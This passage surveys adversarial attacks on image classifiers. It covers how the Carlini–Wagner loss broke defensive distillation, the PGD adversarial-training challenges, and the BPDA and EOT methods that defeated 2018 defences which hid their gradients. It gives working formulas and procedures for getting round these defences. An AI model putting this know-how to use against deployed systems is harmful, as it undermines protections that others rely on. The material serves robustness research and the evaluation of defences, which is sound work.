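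The original experiments showed signs of this. With distillation at temperature 100, the average gradient entry was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. 32-bit numbers are already losing precision at that size. Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as evidence of smoothness. They also averaged the network's confidence over the test images, counting wrong answers as zero, and got 81.06 percent at temperature 20. The network's accuracy was 81.39 percent, so its confidence when it was right must have averaged more than 99 percent.

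The saliency-map attack failed for one of two reasons, depending on the version. Its inventors had originally computed the derivatives from the logits, because the softmax produced extreme values. Against the distilled networks, they told Carlini and Wagner, they used the probabilities instead, and those derivatives came out as zero. The logit version also fails, because it gives every wrong class the same importance, a flaw that larger logits make worse. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and another class's by 15, the attack rejects the pixel even if that other class still has no chance of winning.

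A small correction made the attack work again. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, took derivatives of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a network distilled at temperature 100, the attack produced the target class for 96.4 percent of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. The same version succeeded 86 percent of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels, though Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks.

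### A loss on the logits

The Carlini–Wagner attack is more general and needs no knowledge of the temperature. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a target label $t$, the L2 version looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m,$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right).$$

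With κ = 0, $f$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, and it becomes zero once the two are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ. Szegedy and colleagues had also minimised a weighted sum of size and loss, but they used cross-entropy as the loss.

While the target's logit is below that of class $i$, the gradient of $f$ is $\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t$. It contains no exponentials and no probabilities that could round to zero, so a logit gap of 200 causes no numerical trouble. If all the logits are 100 times larger, $f$ is too, and with κ = 0, dividing $c$ by 100 gives the same optimization problem. The search by Szegedy and colleagues also failed on distilled networks, but it worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it this loss.

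To keep the pixels valid, the attack searches over a new variable $w$ instead of δ:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right).$$

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a pixel value between 0 and 1. For example, $w = 0$ gives 0.5 and $w = 2$ gives 0.98. The attack can therefore use a standard optimiser without clipping pixel values at 0 and 1. Clipping can disrupt the search or leave it stuck.

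The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. If $c$ is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the label stays the same. If it is too large, the search puts too much weight on the target label and changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the changes grew as $c$ increased. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels of a real image and, if rounding spoils the result, adjust pixels one at a time.

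Carlini and Wagner chose $f$ after comparing seven losses on an undefended MNIST network. With three losses that used probabilities, the attack reached a randomly chosen label on only 44 to 55 percent of images, while with the logit loss it always did. The gradient of a probability can be about a million times smaller at the original image than near the adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large later on.

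The L∞ version needs a different penalty because the norm depends only on the largest change, and when the optimiser reduces that change, another grows. The attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack can no longer produce the target class.

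### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained ordinary and distilled networks with the same layers as those in the original study, using a distillation temperature of 100. They then attacked the first 1,000 test images from each dataset. All three versions of their attack succeeded every time on every network. The table gives the average change to an image needed to get a randomly chosen wrong label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

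| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered (L0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the L2 and L∞ changes by roughly 80 percent. Even so, the L∞ change was only 0.023, or about six steps on the 255-step pixel scale, which is within the customary budget of eight. When the attack could produce any wrong label, the average L2 change on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was 0.36, also within the usual budget of 0.5. These averages don't give a robust accuracy, but they are hard to reconcile with a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks.

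Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The saliency-map attack succeeded less often at higher temperatures, as in the original study. However, the average change their L2 attack needed had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature, so raising the temperature hindered the older attack without moving adversarial examples further from the original images.

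The new attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on ordinary networks, it found smaller L2 changes than DeepFool. Using the attack's default settings, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) found in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that its median squared change was about half of DeepFool's on MNIST but about 30 percent larger on CIFAR-10.

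Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradient. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and increased κ until the wrong label had a large lead. At κ = 40, practically all of them fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder. Papernot and other colleagues also evaded distillation through a substitute network in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which uses the name "gradient masking" for defences of this kind. The attack by Brendel and colleagues, which also broke distillation, needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

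### Testing with the attacks at hand

Papernot and colleagues had argued that their defence would not start an arms race. They wrote that existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any network, and that it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the distillation. One way, found later, was to divide the logits by $T$. They had acknowledged that other attacks might still work, and *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) tested FGSM. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, distillation at temperature 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03 percent to under 1.5 percent.

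Both attacks took their gradients through the same saturated softmax, so one numerical fault could defeat both, and their failures were not independent evidence of robustness. That fault doesn't fully explain FGSM's failure. Carlini and Wagner found that the distilled network still resisted FGSM after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not say why. But their own attack had already found adversarial examples for the network, so the failure of a one-step attack like FGSM is no evidence that the network was robust.

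A defence tested only with existing attacks may appear to work because of a weakness in those attacks. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise inventors to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. They also recommend attacking the defended network directly with a strong attack, and checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to the defended one.

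Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the network to put doubtful images in an extra "outlier" class. This time they compared white-box attacks with attacks transferred from other networks and got similar results, which suggests that the protection did not come from masked gradients. They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. A recent survey of defences, *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no longer counts defensive distillation as reliable on its own.

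The numerical problem has recurred since defensive distillation was broken. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 on which PGD's gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until the testers divided the logits by a constant. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that language classifiers could also appear robust because badly calibrated confidence hid the gradients. Adjusting the temperature allowed attacks to find adversarial examples again.

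The logit loss is also vulnerable to extreme rescaling, and it uses only two of the logits at any moment. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) returns to cross-entropy but first rescales the logits according to the gap between the two highest, choosing the scale to minimise rounding error. In the paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this produced stronger attacks than either plain cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner loss.

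## Adversarial training opened to public attack

Adversarial training means attacking a network as it learns and training it to give each altered image the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this in 2014, using FGSM as the attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and then invited anyone to try to break the resulting networks.

### Training on the worst allowed change

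Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this maximum loss as small as possible. If the resulting value were close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the network on those images.

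Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image from a random start, against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their true labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then take the next batch.

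Every batch gets a fresh attack, because images that fooled the network earlier in training may not fool it now.

Step 3 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At a true maximum, a slight shift in the worst δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient computed at that δ still gives the right direction for updating the weights. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

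The choice of attack in step 2 matters a great deal. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 95.1 percent of FGSM-altered test images and 90.3 percent of unaltered ones, but its accuracy on PGD-altered images was 0.0 percent. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to other changes.

Network size also affects adversarial training. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, though they could learn to classify digits in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy from 79.4 to 87.3 percent on clean images and from 43.7 to 45.8 percent under PGD.

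### Results and costs

Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8 percent, and the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps with 20 restarts, reduced that to 89.3 percent. They trained the wide CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and the strongest attack on it, 20 steps from a single start, reduced accuracy to 45.8 percent. The CIFAR-10 test was much lighter, with 20 gradient computations per image compared with 2,000 for MNIST, though they report that other settings did not lower the figure significantly.

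Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much computation per pass over the CIFAR-10 training images as ordinary training, because each weight update requires seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the update itself. With 40 attack steps on MNIST, the factor is about 41.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The loss was 0.4 percentage points on MNIST but 7.9 on CIFAR-10, where the same wide network fell from 95.2 percent with ordinary training to 87.3 percent. A reimplementation in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) lost more, falling from 95.29 to 85.49 percent. The loss can be reduced, however, and RobustBench now lists networks that beat the original in both clean accuracy and robustness, some with clean accuracy above 91 percent.

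### The challenges

Mądry and colleagues had tested their own defence, as Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation, but they then took the unusual step of inviting the public to attack it. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) opened in June 2017. The organisers released the training code and the network's architecture but kept the weights of one trained network secret. Contestants had to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images by at most 0.3 per pixel and email them in. The organisers ran the secret network on each submission and published the best results. They had posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could check later that they had not swapped the network. MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed in July with a limit of 8/255.

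While the weights were secret, contestants had to rely on transfer attacks. They could train their own network with the published code, run a white-box attack on it, and hope the images would also fool the hidden one. This works very well between ordinary networks. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, PGD images made on one ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of another to 0.0 percent. When both networks were adversarially trained, the second network's accuracy was 64.2 percent. Images made on an ordinary network had almost no effect on an adversarially trained one, which still classified 86.0 percent of them correctly.

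The organisers' best transfer attack on MNIST left the network with 96.08 percent accuracy. Within a week, Florian Tramèr, a security researcher, reduced this to 93.54 percent by attacking three adversarially trained copies of the network at once, since a change that fools three copies is more likely to fool a fourth. In September, AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes, reduced accuracy to 92.76 percent. On CIFAR-10, no outside entry on the leaderboard beat the organisers' transfer attack.

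The organisers released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. The MNIST board accepted entries until May 2022. The table gives the accuracy of the two secret networks, in percent, at each stage.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best transfer attack while the weights were secret | 92.76 | 63.39 |
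| Organisers' PGD after the release | 89.62 | 47.04 |
| Lowest figure from outside attackers | 88.00 | 44.00 |

Keeping the networks secret raised their accuracy under attack by about 3 percentage points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. A test that used only transfer attacks would have greatly overstated the robustness of the CIFAR-10 network.

### How outsiders lowered the figures

White-box attacks lowered the model's accuracy on MNIST by 1.62 percentage points in almost four years, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. The first improvements came in 2018, and by August of that year *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) had lowered accuracy to 88.79 percent. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that aims each restart at a different wrong class and raises that class's logit relative to the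 true one. An untargeted attack instead pursues whichever wrong class has the highest logit at its starting point, which may be a class it cannot reach within the perturbation budget.

Gowal and colleagues' new attack, MultiTargeted, reduced accuracy to 88.36 percent on MNIST and 44.03 percent on CIFAR-10. But when they tuned ordinary PGD carefully, it reduced MNIST accuracy further, to 88.21 percent. Both attacks used 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 for the organisers' opening entry. Much of the small fall in MNIST accuracy therefore came from extra computation and tuning.

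Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, improved the starting points instead. Random changes to the pixels hardly alter the logits, so restarts that look different can produce nearly identical logits. Their method picks a random weighting of the ten logits, takes two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum, and starts PGD from there. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the logits of these starting points were about 15 times further apart than those of ordinary random ones. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.00 percent with 3,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 180,000 for MultiTargeted.

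The CIFAR-10 figure fell by 3.04 points in total. The organisers' first entry was a 20-step attack with one random start, and running the same attack from ten random starts accounts for 1.83 of those points.

### Why a small fall is evidence

A failed attack does not by itself prove that a defense is robust, as distillation had shown. These attacks were a stronger test, because the attackers had the weights and code, several years to work, and a public ranking to compete in. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report on a later competition, compares the situation to cryptography, where people come to trust a system after it survives attacks designed specifically against it.

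The same attacks also succeeded against other networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* ran one fixed set of four attacks on 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the inventors' own figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight. For one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from the reported 66.9 percent to 26.93 percent. For the network from the challenge, it fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent, almost exactly the figure that MultiTargeted and Tashiro and colleagues had obtained with other methods.

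Agreement between attacks would mean less if they all followed gradients, since they could then all fail for the same reason. Square Attack, one of the MNIST entries, uses only the network's outputs. It makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. It left the network with 88.25 percent accuracy, within a quarter of a point of the lowest figure on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, in the four-attack test, it left 53.10 percent, well above the gradient attacks' results, as one would expect if the gradients there were useful and not masked.

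These figures are still only upper bounds. The evidence for them is that they stopped changing much under very different kinds of attack, and it applies only to the perturbation budget set in the rules.

### What the MNIST network had learned

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters, of which it used only three, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter does not combine neighbouring pixels, as filters normally do. Followed by a rectified linear unit, it computes

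$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel value $x$, with constants α and β. This is a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the output is zero for any pixel below 0.5. An attacker who brightens a background pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has changed nothing that the later layers can detect.

Nobody had programmed these features in. When Mądry and colleagues built similar ones into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, got surprisingly good results by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an otherwise ordinary network. At ε = 0.3, an attack can push only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding point, and MNIST has few of those. That network kept 64 percent accuracy under their L∞ attacks,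 compared with 88 percent for the adversarially trained one.

Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence is not much better than rounding. They are right about the typical distance to an adversarial example, since the median was 0.34 for both networks, but at the budget of 0.3, 24 percentage points is a real difference. A good part of the MNIST result depends on the gap in brightness between ink and paper, which is probably one reason the same method does so much worse on CIFAR-10.

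Thresholds also fit one particular ε. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it declined more smoothly past the training budget. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) tried training for a larger budget, but it did not help. Their network retrained at ε = 0.4 scored 11.35 percent on both altered and unaltered digits, the same as answering 1 every time. They attributed this to the visibly heavy distortion. It may equally be a failure of training, because the pixel values of ink and background still do not overlap at 0.4.

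### The same network under other norms

Schott and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network under three norms and compared it with an ordinary network. They ran many attacks and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| L∞, at most 0.3 per pixel | 0 | 88 |
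| L2, length at most 1.5 | 8 | 35 |
| L0, at most 12 pixels | 19 | 0 |

When the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, the defended network did worse than the undefended one. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The thresholds may explain this, because they block a small change to every pixel but not a change from black to white in a single pixel. An L2 budget of 1.5 allows two such changes, which the L∞ budget rules out entirely.

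Under L2 attacks, the defended network keeps some advantage, with 35 percent accuracy against 8 percent for the undefended network. Schott and colleagues write in their introduction that the L2 and L0 changes needed to fool the defended network are as small as for undefended networks, which slightly understates its robustness under L2.

In the L2 test, PGD left the defended network with 88 percent accuracy and DeepFool left it with 91 percent, so either attack alone would have made the network look robust. The label-only attack by Brendel and colleagues reduced accuracy to 37 percent. Mądry and colleagues had already found that their L2 version of PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, at which the change can alter the digit for a person too. They suspect that the threshold filters hide the gradient. Nobody designed this defence to mask gradients, but it seems to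 do so for L2 attacks while withstanding every kind of L∞ attack.

Sharma and Chen dropped the L∞ limit in a different way. They made adversarial examples using three ordinary networks, favouring changes concentrated in few pixels, and up to 99.8 percent of them fooled the defended network. They argued that the challenge's rule constrained attackers unrealistically. Their images refute the broad claim that a reader might take from the words "robust network", but not the claim that Mądry and colleagues made, because the images exceed its L∞ limit. The robustness of Schott and colleagues' own alternative also depends on the norm. One version kept 80 percent accuracy under their L2 attacks and 8 percent under L∞.

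### Overfitting to the training images

PGD training avoids the collapse seen in FGSM training, but it still overfits. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an average loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images, equivalent to a probability of about 98 percent for the right class. It misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked this gap during training. In a replication on CIFAR-10, the error rate under a 10-step PGD attack fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Ordinary networks seldom behave like this, and people usually train them for as long as they can.

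The remedy is to stop training early. That alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, a newer method whose inventors had reported a 43.4 percent error rate. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping could match almost all the gains published since 2017. They chose the stopping point for this comparison using the test images, which slightly inflates the result, but the improvement still held up under attacks by others. In the four-attack test, a network from the Rice study kept 53.42 percent accuracy, more than 9 points above the network from the challenge, though below the 58 percent the study had reported.

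Later work tries to stop networks from specialising in the kinds of perturbation PGD tends to produce. Wünsch (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, describes DARD, a recent method by Zou and colleagues. During training, the attack gradually shifts its effort from images the network still classifies correctly to those it already misclassifies. The trained network's output probabilities then serve as labels for another network, as in distillation.

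In his own experiments, Wünsch tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. He retrained adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for larger sets of related images, using conventional training. This was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch and preserved about 66 percent of the robustness. He measured robustness by the smallest change with which an attack succeeded, so his figures, too, are upper bounds on robustness.

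## Nine defences of 2018 and the problem of hidden gradients

The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues held up under public attack, but most other defences presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) did not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine ICLR defences. Seven of them gave attackers useless gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each inventor had set on the attacker. They could not lower the reported robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

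Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the conference and examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table gives each defence's percentage accuracy under their attacks.

| Defence | Test images | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 5 |
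| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 15 |

An L∞ budget of 0.031 is the usual eight steps on the colour scale. The L2 budgets are divided by the number of pixels, so they look much smaller than the L2 lengths in earlier sections. The papers that introduced thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend also combined these methods with adversarial training, but the table shows each method alone.

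### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. Networks can also learn to mask gradients during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes how this happens when the training attack takes only one step, as FGSM does. The network can lower its loss by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface so that a linear approximation fits it badly. In the second case, FGSM produces images that even undefended networks classify easily. This helps explain why FGSM training left a CIFAR-10 network with zero accuracy under PGD.

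A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because a step in the computation jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) combined the encoding with adversarial training and, in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported 79.16 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack they knew. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result with the same attack, then reduced accuracy to 30 percent with their own. Adversarial training alone did better, probably because Buckman, Roy and colleagues had trained their network against a weak attack.

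Random gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that resizes each ImageNet photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, and an adversarial change that works for one may fail for another. In the paper's strongest test, the Inception-v3 network kept at least 32.8 percent accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0 percent.

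Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change of all the stages, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous. Over 100 stages, a rate of 0.9 per stage gives 0.00003, while a rate of 1.1 gives almost 14,000. PixelDefend creates such a chain by "purifying" an image one colour value at a time before classification. It replaces each value with the one, within 16 steps of the original, to which a separate network assigns the highest probability. A CIFAR-10 photograph needs 3,072 replacements, and each depends on the ones before it.

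In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) reported 46 percent accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with this protection, at a budget of eight steps. When they tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, the gradients vanished and the attack returned the images unchanged. They took this as one piece of evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find, but they also published their code and invited others to attack the defence. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9 percent.

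### A substitute on the backward pass

Rounding is the simplest way to shatter a gradient. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, considers a staircase function that rounds each pixel value up to the next of $c$ levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

The function's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. With $c = 255$, the function leaves every ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so the network gives the same labels as before, but a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients sampled around an image, would also wrongly rate the network as highly robust, because the sampled gradients would be zero.

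Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged to compute its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of a classifier $f$ and design it to return nearly the same image, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then treat $g$ as if it changed nothing, which makes its rate of change 1:

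$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of the classifier, taken at the preprocessed image.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel up to the next tenth, and an attack can change a pixel with the value 0.46 by at most 0.1. The classifier receives 0.5 and computes the score $s(u) = u - 0.55$, making a mistake when the score is positive. Here the score is −0.05, so the answer is right. Raising the pixel to 0.47 or 0.48 still gives 0.5 after rounding, so the true gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel.

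With BPDA, the attacker uses the gradient of $s$ with respect to the rounded value. This gradient is 1, so the attacker raises the pixel. If each step is 0.03, the first takes the pixel to 0.49, which still rounds up to 0.5. The second takes it to 0.52, which rounds up to 0.6. The score is then 0.05 and the classifier is wrong, after a change of only 0.06.

When a step's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs a different substitute. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the thermometer code is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues replaced it on the backward pass with

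$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\left(\max\left(x - \tfrac{k}{l},\ 0\right),\ 1\right),$$

which rises steadily once $x$ passes the threshold. Without adversarial training, the encoding had kept 50 percent accuracy at ε = 0.031 under the inventors' attack. With BPDA it kept 1 percent at less than half that budget.

Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes works much less well, because the attacker is then attacking a different network. This was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real purifier to get the output but skips its 3,072 stages when computing the gradient. Because this gradient is approximate, each step is less accurate and the attack often needs more steps.

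### Averaging over random draws

For a random defence, the attacker wants a change that works on average. If the defence draws a transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

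Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial examples that fool classifiers from many viewpoints. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Suppose one pixel's gradient entry follows a bell curve across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37 percent of the time, but averaging ten draws reduces that to about 15 percent. An attack that takes hundreds of steps, with new draws at each one, can tolerate that much error.

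Xie and colleagues had ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible" and had attacked 21 fixed patterns instead. EOT does not need to process every pattern at once, because it draws a new sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the defence's accuracy to 0.0 percent, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The defence had earlier come second of 107 entries in a public competition, after tests against 156 attacks. That entry also used an adversarially trained network, so the two results are not directly comparable, but its high rank did not show that random resizing could withstand an attack designed for it.

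Random defences can also have numerical faults. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly set some of a trained network's intermediate values to zero, without retraining it. The method is more likely to keep larger values, and it scales up those it keeps to compensate for the rest. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack, but they also had to fix exploding gradients caused by division by numbers very close to zero. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 9 percent at ε = 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

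Athalye and colleagues write that the inventors tested this defence only with single gradient steps. But the inventors included an iterative attack with averaged gradients in their paper, and described it as expensive and noisy. The numerical fault may be why that attack didn't expose the weakness.

Attacking some defences requires both EOT and BPDA. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) includes image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images and picks at random among the closest matches. Quilting is random and has no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues combined the two methods to attack it. The paper's strongest transformation had kept more than 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and the attack reduced that to zero.

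### The partial break and the two that held

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a network $G$ trained to generate realistic digits from lists of random numbers $z$. Before classifying an image $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. Backpropagating through this search gives poor gradients, so Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images:

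$$\min_z \ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. This is their third remedy, called reparameterization: the attacker searches over $z$ instead of pixels and never has to differentiate the defence's search. It always found an adversarial example, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended network required. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them.

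This attack failed against the actual defence, which searches imperfectly and often turns the adversarial images into something else. BPDA worked on 45 percent of images, with changes whose L2 length, divided by the 784 pixels, was at most 0.0051. The undivided limit is about 4, far more than the 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used in their MNIST tests. This is the weakest of the seven breaks. It shows that the inventors' own white-box attack was too weak, but not how much robustness remains against changes of ordinary size.

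Ma and colleagues used a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality to detect adversarial images, based on unusual distances between the network's internal representations of these images and those of other images. They argued that the detector was hard to evade, though they did not present it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without following its gradient. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier, and the detector classified 97 percent of them as harmless, compared with 98 percent of unaltered images.

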